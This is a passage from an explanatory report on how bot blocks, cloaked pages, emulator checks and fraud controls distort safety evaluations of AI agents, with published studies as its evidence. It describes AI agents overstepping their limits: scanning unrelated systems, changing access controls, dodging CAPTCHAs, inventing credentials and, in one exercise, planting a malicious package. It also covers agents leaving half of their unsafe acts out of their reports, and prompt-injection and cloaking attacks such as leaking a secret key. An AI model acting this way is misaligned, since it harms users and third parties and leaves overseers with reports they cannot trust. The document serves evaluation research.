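Chen and colleagues sort the differences into six forms, one of which is denial. Reduction removes part of the text, substitution might show other items or another country's version, and augmentation adds text. In prerendering, some sites send crawlers ready-made pages. Agent-directed text may contain instructions or advertising.

Together, the five forms other than denial affected 3.2 to 4.6% of sites, depending on the AI name. The unknown bot encountered them on 2.9% of sites, so the effect specific to AI names is 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Much of the rest consists of shorter or differently arranged pages that sites send to any visitor without a browser's name. These pages would be a nuisance at worst for most safety tests, unless the missing part contained the choice being tested.

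Text that only AI systems receive was very rare. A language model marked 177 sites as possible cases, but most of the marked passages were block notices and sign-in prompts. The researchers read the candidates and kept four sites. Two served documentation written for coding agents, one put a preamble for AI readers before its documentation, and one served advertising.

Text written for machines is easier to find on pages that everyone receives. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems, on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Because the search looked at only one copy of each page, it cannot show whether people received the same text. In the PARALLAX sweep, Chen and colleagues found wording typical of such instructions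 in the copies that 77 sites sent to AI visitors, and 76 of those sites sent the same text to browsers.

### An advertisement for AI readers

The advertising came from a major news publisher. Chen and colleagues do not name it in their results, but they match it to the publicly reported case of *Time* magazine. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reported in July 2026 that the magazine had begun to convert its pages into plain-text versions for AI systems and to sell advertisements in them. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. The advertisements consist of questions and answers about the buyer, labeled as sponsored content. *Time*'s partner firm then puts the same questions to AI search engines to measure the advertisements' effect.

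Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested articles under different names. Requests under the names used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received the plain-text version, and about a quarter of those pages carried an advertisement. On these pages, the advertisement came before the article and made up 41 to 70% of the document. Requests under the names of Chrome and Google's search crawler received the normal page. The advertisements are labeled as sponsored, but Lane doubts that this helps much, because software that splits a long page into pieces may pass on the advertiser's answers without the label.

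Lane first concluded that *Time* was turning away three AI services, a mistake other evaluators could easily make. The program used for the first requests had been refused when it sent those services' names, but a second program sent the same names and received the pages with the advertisements. After ruling out other explanations, Lane suspects that the site's defences detected a mismatch between the declared name and the first program's connection traces. The refusals reflected how the site treated that program rather than its policy towards AI services.

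### Effects on an agent's answers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a different page changes what an agent tells its user. They took 331 pages with altered content and 38 that refused visitors using an AI name, and gave the copies to six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model wrote a three-sentence summary and answered a question about what the site offered. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information than from the browser's copy. Because answers can also differ when a page changes on its own, the judge also compared answers from two Chrome copies. It found a material difference in up to 25% of those comparisons, and the team subtracted this rate from the results.

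After the subtraction, refusals changed the answers on 83 to 100% of the pages, reductions on 61 to 78% and substitutions on 31 to 60%, depending on the model. The figure for refusals is unsurprising, since a model that has read only an error page can hardly describe the site. Reductions are more worrying for an evaluator because they leave no trace in the log. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of comparisons. The models only summarised and answered questions, so the experiment did not test whether an altered page would change a decision to act, such as paying with a stranger's card.

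### Decoy pages and staged demonstrations

Websites could mislead agents much more than these sweeps suggest. Cloudflare already sells one way to do so, a decoy maze that adds links invisible to people to a customer's normal pages. The links lead to accurate scientific facts unrelated to the site. Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into such material, so a visitor who does is very likely a program. Verified crawlers do not get the links. Cloudflare's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, still described the feature in August 2026.

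How often agents end up in the maze is unknown. Cloudflare's announcement does not give the number of sites that use the maze, and Chen and colleagues do not count decoys separately. An agent that works from screenshots would have little reason to follow an invisible link, but one that reads the page's code might follow it.

Other evidence comes from sites that researchers built to show what is possible. In October 2025 SPLX, a company that sells AI security, published *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack*. SPLX had built a website for an invented designer. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while visitors that identified themselves as AI services received a version that accused the designer of sabotage and ethical violations. OpenAI's Atlas browser repeated the accusations. In another test, SPLX showed AI readers an inflated résumé for one of five invented job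 candidates. Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked them first. When the same model read the version meant for people, it gave the candidate 26 points and ranked them last. Chen and colleagues mention the false biography alongside *Time*'s advertisements as a reported case, but SPLX invented its subject and controlled the site.

Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested an attack using an internal site that showed people a normal page of technical documentation. When the server recognised an agent, it asked the agent to identify itself with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three models tested (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro), but Zychlinski does not report the number of trials. There was no comparison in which everybody received the request, so the test shows that these models would hand over a key, but not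 that hiding the request from people made them more willing. Hiding the request matters because a user who checked the page, or a scanner that the site took for a person, would find nothing wrong.

None of the four sites that served AI-only text in the PARALLAX sweep attempted such an attack. This is good evidence that these attacks were rare on popular sites in October 2026, at least against visitors that only declare an AI name. The sweep would have missed a site that attacked only a vendor's verified agents, because that site would have served PARALLAX the normal page.

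## What happens on phones, where apps check for emulators and fraud?

A phone app runs on the device itself, so it can examine the hardware, the operating system and other software, whereas a website can examine only the visitor's connection and browser. The company behind the app can link what it finds to an account with a phone number and a payment history. If the shop in the gift-card example sold through an app, it could determine whether the agent was on a real phone, and how far to trust the account, before the agent tapped anything.

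Many tests of phone agents use emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. An evaluator can run hundreds at once and return each to the same starting state before every task. Physical phones are slower, cost more and keep traces of earlier runs.

### How an app recognises an emulator

In the simplest checks, an app reads Android's record of the device's maker, model and software version. On an emulator, this record often contains values that no phone on sale would have. The app can also check whether identifiers that every phone has, such as a serial number, are missing or set to a known dummy value. Other checks look for features of a physical phone, since an emulator may lack telephone service or a working motion sensor.

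The most technical checks test how the processor behaves. Emulators often translate a phone's processor instructions into the computer's own, one block at a time. The translated program normally gives the same results, but a few unusual operations work differently than they would on a phone's chip.

In *ARAP* (2024), Suo, Xue and colleagues measured how common these checks are. They collected 117,171 Android apps from 2016 to 2023 and built a tool that searches an app's code for the combinations of system calls and text that make up a check. The tool also runs the app on a physical phone, taps at random and records which system functions the app calls. The table gives the results for 11,918 apps from 2023 counted as harmless because no scanner on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, had flagged them.

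| What the app examines | Share of apps (%) |
|---|---|
| Build record (maker, model, version) | 87.2 |
| Device identifiers | 69.1 |
| Text associated with emulators | 41.1 |
| Sensors | 17.2 |
| Hardware components | 12.3 |
| Processor behaviour (most common test) | 4.7 |
| Telephone service | 2.7 |

Of these apps, 95.7% contained at least one check for an emulator or a similar virtual environment, up from 81.4% in 2016. Malware also makes such checks, but in this collection it did so much less often than harmless apps. The tool seems reliable. Three members of the team analysed 300 apps by hand, spending three to eight hours on each, and the tool agreed with them on every broad category of check.

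Suo and colleagues counted code that checks for an emulator but did not measure what apps do with the result, so 95.7% is not the share of apps that refuse to run on one. An app may only record the result in a crash report, or send it to a server that weighs it with other evidence. The count could also be too low in a way that matters for agents, because the tool tapped at random and did not log in, so it could miss checks that run only after a user signs in.

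Suo and colleagues counted checks for emulators together with checks for debugging, tampering and similar interference. Shopping, food and drink, and travel apps had the highest average counts, and finance apps also ranked high. In the web measurements by Chen and colleagues, shopping and travel sites were among those that most often refused AI names. The apps and sites where an agent can spend money are therefore likely to be the hardest to test.

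A physical phone can also fail some of these checks. About two-thirds of the 2023 apps looked for signs of root access, which gives a user full control over the phone's system. If an evaluator enables root access to record more of what the agent does, an app may treat them as a suspicious user.

### What device attestation adds

All the checks so far rely on what the app can observe, and an altered system can give it false answers. Device attestation moves the decision from the app to a server. The phone's maker builds a secret key into protected hardware. When an app asks for proof, the phone uses the key to sign a statement about its condition, and the app's server, or a service such as Google's, verifies the signature. An emulator can imitate a phone's model name, but it can't produce this signature without the key.

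Suo and colleagues found that only 8.0% of the 2023 apps used Google's attestation services. That figure is three years old and is weak evidence about the Chinese apps discussed later in this section. China blocks Google, and phone makers there have built their own replacements for Google's layer of services, as Sacks (2026) explains in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*.

Attestation checks only that the device is genuine and its software unmodified. It does not check whether a person or a program is tapping the screen, so an agent that the manufacturer has built into the phone could in principle pass.

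### How risk control scores accounts and logins

Risk control is how a service scores logins, devices and transactions for fraud. When someone signs in, the service can compare the device, network and location with those the account has used before. For a payment, it can also consider the amount, the recipient and the age of the account. A low-risk login goes through with no extra step. A riskier one leads to a text-message code, a face scan or a CAPTCHA, and a very risky one to a forced logout or a limit on the account. Emulator checks and attestation can both feed into this score.

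The gift-card test would look suspicious to such a system. The evaluator opened the account last week and has bought nothing with it. Twenty other new accounts use the same office network, and the first activity on this one is entering a stranger's card. No single fact proves fraud, but a service that ignored the combination would lose a lot of money. Someone using the agent outside the test may have had an account for six years on one phone, so the same model with the same instruction could reach the payment step without any extra check.

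Scores also depend on past activity. The evaluator can reset an emulator after each run, but not what the service has stored about the account.

### Why some testers moved to physical phones

The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (Cao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the phone maker Xiaomi that operates phones by looking at the screen and tapping. The report says that mainstream commercial apps commonly detect emulators, so many of them cannot run reliably on one. Risk control also produces states that are hard to reproduce on an emulator, such as CAPTCHAs, expired logins and requests for manual verification. The team therefore trains and tests its agent mainly on hundreds of physical phones from nearly ten brands, along with dozens of tablets.

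Cao and colleagues still use emulators and similar sandboxes for apps that run stably and have relatively mild account risk control. This is sensible, but a test that used only emulators would keep the apps with the weakest defences, just as a web test does when it drops the shops that block it.

Tests on physical phones still ran into risk control. The software that assigns tasks keeps a profile of each phone, including its risk-control level and whether its accounts are available. According to the report, a phone can lose its login, trigger an app's risk control or enter a cooldown period at any time. Staff can then take over the phone from a browser and deal with the verification page by hand. This keeps the tests running, but users who get the same page have no maintenance team to deal with it for them.

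The agent also learns to stop at such pages. Cao and colleagues sorted more than fifty causes of trouble into 14 labels, including CAPTCHAs, payment authentication and manual verification. When one of these blocks the task, the agent should stop or hand control back to the user. In a fraud test, an agent trained this way might fill in the stranger's card and stop at the payment password because it is a security step, without ever objecting to the fraud.

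*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses real phones for similar reasons. The benchmark has 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps. Using real devices allowed it to include apps that require a login, which an earlier benchmark, SPA-Bench, could not support. To undo the effects of each round of tests, an agent performs 255 reset tasks, such as emptying a shopping basket. These resets worked more than 90% of the time, but some actions cannot be undone because they change something on the company's server.

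One part of MobileBench-OL tests how agents cope with disturbances. At each step, there is a 20% chance that a tap is repeated or ignored, a page loads slowly, or a pop-up appears. The disturbances do not include the forced logouts and account restrictions that risk control causes, so an agent could do well on this part without any practice in handling them.

Both projects come from Xiaomi and share several authors, so they are not independent evidence. But Sun and colleagues also chose physical phones for their misuse tests, for much the same reason. The claim that some apps fail on emulators is therefore well supported, but neither project reports what share of apps failed, so the size of the problem remains unmeasured.

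### RealMobile and AndroidWorld

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark, RealMobile, which runs entirely on physical phones with live apps and logged-in test accounts. It has 100 tasks in 14 apps, including shopping, travel, video and instant messaging apps. More than half involve several apps. In one, the agent must find a train in a travel app, work out the taxi journey to the station in a map app and put the cheapest self-heating rice in a grocery basket.

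Experts split each task into steps, typically three to six, and an agent earns partial credit for each one it completes. Some errors, such as sending a message to the wrong person or making an unauthorised payment, cancel the whole score. Payment tasks end at the final confirmation page, so no money moves and the agent doesn't reach the point where a payment service would make its last fraud check.

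The report gives eleven models' scores on both RealMobile and AndroidWorld, a widely used benchmark that runs on emulators. The table shows task completion rates for six of them.

| Model | AndroidWorld (%) | RealMobile (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-GUI-0 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-30B | 77.6 | 21.0 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 73.7 | 16.0 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 70.7 | 33.0 |
| Seed 1.8 | 70.7 | 65.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 |

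A good score on AndroidWorld does not predict a good score on RealMobile. UI-Venus-1.5-30B comes within two points of Xiaomi's agent on AndroidWorld but falls 51 points behind it on RealMobile. Cao and colleagues take the open models' low scores as a sign that training on emulators and public benchmarks transfers poorly to real phones, which have changing account states, payment authentication and risk control.

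The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the device, because the tasks differ as much as the devices do. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps, most of them simple tools such as a clock, a recipe book and a file manager. RealMobile uses large Chinese commercial apps and often requires an agent to carry information from one to another. Xiaomi also trained its agent on the same kind of phones and apps it used for the test. Measuring the device's effect would require running the same tasks in the same apps on both devices.

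App defences seem to explain little of the gap, because an app's device checks respond to the phone, which stays the same when the evaluator swaps one model for another. Yet MAI-UI-8B and Seed 1.8 tied on AndroidWorld and finished 32 points apart on RealMobile. A more likely reason is that the models differ in how well they handle long tasks in Chinese apps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the comparison, completed 85% of the RealMobile tasks, so blocks can have stopped it in at most 15%. Outright refusals by apps seem to be uncommon on phones that a company carefully prepares and maintains.

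Only seven of RealMobile's tasks test what its report calls safety constraints, where the agent should refuse operations that cost money, change an account or cannot be undone. Examples are buying a year's membership of a music service and deleting the user's Weibo account. A user might legitimately want to do either, unlike the gift-card fraud, so these tasks measure caution more than resistance to misuse.

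The report combines the seven tasks with nine others in which the agent should notice that a request is impossible, such as a cycling route from Beijing to New York. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 62.5% of the 16, and Xiaomi's agent in 43.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 25% of these tasks and 10% of the basic ones, and this was the strongest of the four areas for UI-TARS-1.5. These figures contradict Cao and colleagues' claim that this is the weakest area for every model they evaluated. The combined score doesn't show how any model did on the seven safety tasks alone.

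### Which apps are missing

Tests tend to omit apps that will not run on the test equipment. For example, the 20 AndroidWorld apps, which Cao and colleagues list in an appendix, include a text-messaging app and an expense tracker but no internet messaging service, bank, payment service or shop. Chrome is the only one through which an agent could easily reach a business at risk from fraud.

Simple substitutes like these are adequate for many purposes. For example, an evaluator can use the text-message app to learn whether an agent forwards private information to a stranger. But the expense tracker is a poor substitute for a bank. It records any payment the agent enters, whereas a bank asks for a password, may question an unusual recipient and can freeze the account. A test with the tracker would leave out the pauses in which a hesitant agent might reconsider and the obstacles that might lead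 a determined one to try something worse.

Moving to physical phones has closed only part of this gap. Xiaomi's list of 100 popular commercial apps for collecting training data includes Taobao and other large shops, three telephone companies and two apps for stock-market investors. It does not include WeChat, Alipay or any bank. WeChat is China's main messaging service and also handles payments and bookings, and Alipay is one of the country's main payment services. The report does not explain the omission, which may be due as much to the risk to real accounts as to technical barriers. RealMobile's 14 apps, which were selected separately, do include instant messaging.

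### The Doubao phone in December 2025

Xiaomi's experience comes from a laboratory, but customers have also used an agent on a genuine phone. On 1 December 2025 the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153 with Doubao, an agent from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Doubao was part of the phone's operating system and could read the screen and tap in other companies' apps. ZTE sold this first version to developers and people in the industry for 3,499 yuan (about $495).

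Apps began blocking Doubao within two days. Lv, Li and Zheng (2025), in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, reported that WeChat had forcibly logged out several users after Doubao tried to operate it. Those users saw a message about an abnormal login environment. The apps of two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, showed warnings telling users to disable the assistant before continuing. Taobao and Alipay also blocked the phone, according to Sacks.

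WeChat said that it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security and risk controls. If that is right, a system built to catch stolen accounts and automated spam logged users out because their phones behaved in an unfamiliar way, and nobody at WeChat needed to decide to keep ByteDance out. Commercial rivalry is another possible explanation, since WeChat's owner, Tencent, competes with ByteDance for users' attention. Sacks describes a dispute in China over this question, with one side pointing to data security and the other to a fight over traffic. The banks also had a practical difficulty, because they could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's.

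ByteDance quickly cut back the agent. It removed WeChat automation on 3 December, according to Fu (符, 2026) in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*. Two days later the company announced limits on what the agent could do in financial apps, games and apps that pay users small rewards for activity.

If an evaluator had tested Doubao on 1 December and published the results a week later, they would already have been out of date. By then the agent had lost some of its riskiest opportunities, such as sending messages to a user's WeChat contacts, without any change in the model's inclinations. The reports do not include the number of users who lost access, so they cannot be used to calculate a refusal rate. They do show that an agent using a real customer's account on an unmodified retail phone can face restrictions that the customer would not face when using another phone by hand.

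### The second phone and the list of refusals

ByteDance released a consumer version in September 2026 on a new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra. This time it also published a protocol that lets app developers declare whether agents may operate their apps and set different rules for particular pages and actions. For the first 30 days, other companies' apps were off limits to the agent unless those companies had agreed. Reporters from National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), in *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), tried the phone on the day it went on sale and could not get the agent to post, order food or shop inside WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao.

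About a week later, players of Tencent's game Honor of Kings began to report that when they logged in on the new phone, the game warned of an abnormal device environment and kicked them out. According to *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026), by the technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), some received short bans for using "third-party assistive tools". ByteDance replied that its agent had not performed any operation in the game. Journalists then tested the phone and found that it triggered the warning even with automation switched off.

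If those tests are accurate, the game must have reacted to something about the phone or its software, because the agent made no taps. The game would then treat a person playing by hand as a suspected cheat because their phone contains an agent. An evaluator who compared the agent with a human on that phone would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the game was treating the agent normally. The comparison would also need a human on an ordinary phone. Yicai Global reported in *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone Assistant* (2026) that the cause was still unconfirmed as of mid-October.

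The 30 days ended on 14 October, and ByteDance published a list of apps that had refused. The list had 153 entries at first and 155 after two updates that day. GeekPark counted 66 apps from Tencent and its affiliates and 23 from Alibaba and its affiliates, including WeChat, Taobao and Alipay. The list also included two large banks, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China and China Merchants Bank, and the AI apps DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi. Most large state-owned banks and the shopping company JD.com had not refused. ByteDance said that it would gradually open the apps that had not refused, in order of risk, and would never operate the ones that had refused.

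The list gives no reasons, but Lv (吕, 2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*, suggests that they vary by type of app: private messages for social networks, disputed orders and refunds for shops, identity checks for banks, and fairness for competitive games. Users can still install and open all of these apps by hand.

Under the restrictions of December 2025, an app's own defences reacted to the phone. Now ByteDance's software does not act in a listed app, and the app may never encounter the agent. The list does not bind an evaluator who runs the model behind Doubao with ordinary automation software on a physical phone. The test agent could then commit fraud on Taobao, which the product would not have opened. That finding would be relevant to the model's inclinations but would overstate what a customer could do with the phone in October 2026, the opposite of the usual mismatch.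 The list is updated every Wednesday, so what a customer can do may differ a week later.

In June 2026 Tencent began letting companies open their services inside WeChat to AI, Fu reports, and JD.com, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi were among the first to try it. A developer can authorise an AI to use its existing service or write special functions for it. An agent that orders lunch through such a function has the company's permission and does not have to find buttons or close pop-ups. In a safety test where the agent taps through the same restaurant's ordinary screens, it would get different information and different chances to stop, and the service would probably treat it with a different level of suspicion.

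## How do these checks distort a safety result?

Most safety evaluations of agents come down to one number, the share of runs that ended in harm. In the gift-card test, that is the share of runs in which the agent bought the card with a stranger's details. For a run to count, the agent has to reach the payment form and submit the card, and the shop has to accept the payment. The number is therefore a product:

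harm rate = reach rate × attempt rate × completion rate

The reach rate is the share of all runs that get to the step with the safety-relevant choice. The attempt rate is the share of those runs in which the agent tries to do the harmful thing, and the completion rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Only the attempt rate describes the agent's disposition, meaning how it tends to choose when it has the choice. The shop's software can change the other two rates on its own. A CAPTCHA on the product page lowers the reach rate, and a fraud check on the card lowers the completion rate. Either can bring the harm rate to zero, even for an agent that would pay whenever it could.

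*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such stages separately while studying a different fault, in which an agent receives a genuine tool result that belongs to another task. For example, an agent that should cancel one order might receive the status of another and cancel that one instead. In an email task with no defence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 left the final records wrong in 80% of trials. Each of the several defences tested cut that figure to zero. One kept the misplaced result from reaching the agent. Another let the result through but rejected the action that followed, and with that defence the agent produced the wrong action in every trial. The final records alone could not have shown whether the agent had produced the wrong action. The percentages are rough because each configuration had only about ten trials.

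### Two hundred runs

Suppose the evaluator runs the gift-card test 200 times. The shop blocks the agent before the payment form in 60 runs. In the other 140, the agent buys the card 35 times and refuses 105 times. The reach rate is 140/200, or 70%, and the attempt rate is 35/140, or 25%. Every purchase the agent attempts goes through, so the completion rate is 100%. Multiplying the three rates gives a harm rate of 17.5%.

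An evaluator who reports 17.5% (35 of 200 runs) as the agent's willingness to commit fraud is counting all 60 blocked runs as refusals. That rate is right only if the agent would have refused in every blocked run. If it would have bought the card every time, the rate would be 47.5% (95 of 200). The results are consistent with any rate in between, so 17.5% is the estimate most favorable to the agent.

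Leaving out the blocked runs gives a rate of 25%. That is right only if the blocked tasks resemble the rest, so that the agent would have bought the card in 15 of the 60 blocked runs. If the shop's software reacts mainly to visitors who go straight to the most expensive cards, and the agent does this when it has already accepted the instruction, it might have bought the card in 40 of them. The rate over all 200 runs would then have been 37.5%. If the blocks had fallen mostly on tasks that the agent nearly always refuses, the rate would have been close to 17.5%.

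More runs would not narrow the range from 17.5 to 47.5%, because its width, 30 percentage points, is the share of runs that the shop blocked. With 140 independent runs, sampling error puts the 25% between about 18 and 32%. Ten times as many runs with the same share of blocks would shrink that interval to between 23 and 27%, which looks precise, but the wider range would not change.

A check at the payment stage has a different effect because the agent has already made its choice. If the shop's fraud software rejected 28 of the 35 payments, the harm rate would fall to 3.5%, but the attempt rate would still be 25%, and the evaluator could read it directly from the log.

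### Which runs go missing

Blocked tasks often differ from the rest. Shops and travel sites refuse agents with recognised AI names more often than documentation sites do, so in a test that covers many kinds of site, tasks that involve money will be overrepresented among the blocked runs.

*Permission Denied* (2026) found similar clustering among coding agents on machines with strict security rules. About a third of 2,051 trials had at least one denial. Five of the 88 tasks with complete records accounted for half of all denials, while 14 tasks had none. On tasks that the rules affected, failing trials recorded 2.7 times as many denials as passing ones. The study rightly calls these associations rather than causes, since a denial can make a trial fail, but an agent that is already struggling may also try more things and be denied more often. In both cases, an evaluator who discards every run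 with a denial discards mostly hard tasks.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *MobileWorldSafety* to work out all three factors for real agents. They planted malicious instructions in emails, web pages, files and other content on Android phones, then gave six agents 142 ordinary tasks that should have led them to that content. If an agent never reached it, they labelled the run "Run Failed" and excluded it from their attack success rate. In the table, attempts are attacks that an agent carried out fully or partly, and completions are only those it carried out fully.

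| Model | Reached the planted text (%) | Attempted the harm, of those (%) | Completed it, of attempts (%) | Completed it, of all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 91.5 | 66.9 | 87.4 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.3 | 51.6 | 92.2 | 41.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 83.1 | 49.2 | 79.3 | 32.4 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 84.5 | 47.5 | 70.2 | 28.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 74.6 | 44.3 | 83.0 | 27.5 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 62.7 | 40.4 | 80.6 | 20.4 |

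Across all tasks, Gemini-3-Pro completed the harm 2.6 times as often as MAI-UI-8B, but among runs that reached the planted text, it attempted the harm only 1.7 times as often. Much of MAI-UI-8B's apparent safety comes from the 53 tasks in which it never found the text. Its attempt rate over the whole set would have been 62.7% if it had obeyed the text in all of those tasks, and 25.4% if it had obeyed in none. For Gemini-3-Pro, the same range is 61.3% to 69.7%. Only an extreme assumption would reverse the order of those two models, but the ranges of the four models between them overlap too much to rank those four from the counts.

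The runs in this test failed because the agents lacked ability. The apps ran in emulators and the planted web pages were stored locally, so no outside site could block the agents. Failures caused by a site would affect the rate in the same way. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that GUI-Owl and MAI-UI, which specialise in operating screens, have low rates largely because they had trouble getting through the tasks. But the rates already exclude runs that never reached the text, so this explanation works only if the agents would have obeyed the text more often in those runs. That is possible, but nobody observed it.

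### Harm that the site prevented

The most obvious distortion occurs when a site stops a harmful act and the evaluator credits the agent. Recording why an act failed can give a very different picture, as hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) shows. hCaptcha, which sells bot detection, asked five browser agents to carry out 20 kinds of abuse, such as trying out lists of card numbers or resetting someone else's password. It recorded refusals separately from "missing feature" cases, in which only a technical limit kept the agent from finishing. Across the five products, the agents completed 81 of 89 cases and held to a refusal in two. The missing-feature column adds up to 16.

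hCaptcha ran this test, and its report ends by advertising its own product for detecting agents. The report quotes testers' notes but not whole transcripts, and its columns are inconsistent. Claude is listed as completing all 18 of its cases but also as lacking a feature in three. *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't* (Wolffarth, 2025), an article by an hCaptcha manager, concludes that the agents' vendors had put no meaningful safeguards in place. But in 15 of the cases in the table, the testers had to rephrase the request or use a simple trick before the agent complied, so some safeguard had worked at least once. The products tested also date from October 2025 and are no longer current.

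The distinction between refusing to act and lacking the means to act still matters, especially for payments. Three of the agents entered a made-up expiry date and security code, which a real shop's payment check would presumably reject. A grader who looked only for completed purchases would then record no harm, although the agent had done everything it could to pay.

### Attacks that never arrive

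Many safety evaluations test whether an agent resists manipulation by a third party. The evaluator plants an instruction where the agent should read it, and counts the runs in which the agent obeys. If a site's defences keep the planted text from the agent during a run, that run looks like resistance.

Suppose an evaluator posts a product review on a live shop, telling any AI that reads it to send the customer's home address to a stranger. The shop detects the test harness and serves it a shortened page without reviews. The agent never sees the instruction, so it buys the right product and doesn't send the address. The missing reviews are harder to notice than a CAPTCHA because the agent still completes the user's task, and an evaluator who checks only for task completion will find nothing wrong.

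*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) guards against part of this by recording separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, whether it tried to interact with that page, and whether the attack succeeded. On a fake login page, typing any text while the sign-in page is on screen counts as an interaction, so the attempt is recorded even if the site later rejects it. Some attacks in the benchmark start a download directly and have no page to reach. For those, the benchmark can record only success or failure, and a failure may mean that the agent resisted or that it never saw the bait.

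Blocks can also make attacks look stronger than they are. If a test measures whether an attack spoils the user's task, a site that spoils the task by refusing the agent produces the same result. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) addressed a related problem, that tasks sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, by repeating 60 of its cases without the attack, three times for each combination of agent and model. One of its two failure measures was 16 to 27 percentage points higher under attack, and the other was 1 to 15 points higher. This comparison also removes the effect of blocks if the site blocks runs with and without the attack equally often.

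### Workarounds

When a block stops an agent, the agent may do something worse than the evaluator meant to test. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks, such as fetching a file from a researcher's home page, and simulated harmless errors along the way, such as a missing page or a server reply that it had received too many requests. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent responded with at least one unsafe act of medium or high severity. Some agents scanned systems unrelated to the task, and others changed access controls or contacted third parties without permission. The agents left half of these acts out of their reports to the user.

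The "too many requests" reply is the simulated error most like a bot check, and Gundelach and colleagues counted it as a block in their survey of websites. With GPT-5, the grader (itself a language model) flagged attempts to get around this error in 44 of 72 runs. The count depended heavily on the harness, with 2 of 18 runs flagged in OpenAI's Codex and 17 of 18 in an academic harness called the HAL Generalist Agent. The harness therefore affects what an agent does at a block as well as how often it meets one.

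In one trial run, an agent built on GPT-5.2 was looking for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. It wrote a script to guess other addresses on the site, and sent so many queries to a search engine that the engine temporarily blocked it. It then downloaded every text file from the researcher's public code repositories. One file contained test questions for AI safety, including requests for help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. Jha and colleagues dropped the website from the study.

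*Agent Meltdowns* used ordinary errors, which users' agents also encounter, so the misconduct is not an artefact of testing. The misconduct rate is biased, however, when the test set-up runs into many more errors than the product would. An agent that misbehaves after errors is less worrying if it meets them on one page in a hundred than on one page in five. The number of denials can also mislead. In *Permission Denied*, trials that hit the block on outgoing network connections recorded 10.5 denials on average, because agents kept trying, while trials that lacked a system privilege recorded 1.4. An evaluator who counts denied actions instead of runs would mostly measure how persistently agents retry.

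Agents also behave very differently from one another at actual bot checks. Besides Claude's 20 refusals of a CAPTCHA and Skyvern's invented credentials, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that Skyvern tried the CAPTCHA vendor's own website or posted repeatedly on the test site. When ChatGPT's agent got stuck at a Cloudflare check, it sometimes went to the researchers' other test sites and clicked buttons there, as if a less protected site could give it access to the protected one.

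The researchers had told every agent to stop and report a block after one retry, so these agents ignored an instruction as well as a barrier. However, one of the study's two prompts also permitted ways around the check, and the description of these acts does not include which prompt each agent received. The agent that invented credentials may have had some permission to get around the check.

### A different task

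A block or an altered page can leave the agent working on a task that the evaluator did not set. The agent in ClawBench that met a verification page on Zillow moved to another rental site, which may be the best thing to do for a user who wants a flat. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests this kind of recovery by measuring whether agents can still meet the user's goal when a page has moved, a human check blocks access or a regional restriction applies. The benchmark treats CAPTCHAs as needing a person, not an unauthorised bypass, so it does not reward agents for defeating them.

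When an agent in a safety test moves to another shop, the test conditions change. If the original shop warns customers that it reports stolen cards and the next shop doesn't, the agent may be more willing to pay there. If the next shop sells no gift cards, the agent can't choose whether to buy one. The original shop can cause the same effects by altering its page. Leaving out the gift card makes the agent look safer, while leaving out the warning removes a reason to refuse and may make the agent look more dangerous.

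The direction of this bias is therefore unpredictable, and the three factors do not help much. An agent that reads a page without the warning has still reached the payment form, and its attempt still counts, but the attempt rate now describes a choice made without the warning. Chen, Chen and Karray found that removing parts of a page often changed what models told their users. Nobody seems to have measured how often such changes affect a decision to do harm.

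### Signs of a test

A challenge page might also make a model suspect that it is in a test. Models can often tell test transcripts from real ones, but that does not show that bot checks help them do so. The nearest evidence comes from an incident Anthropic described in September 2026. Anthropic had instructed its model Mythos 5 to break into a target in an exercise that was supposed to be sealed off but was connected to the internet. The model decided to plant a malicious package in PyPI, a public index of Python software, and had to pass a CAPTCHA to open an account there.

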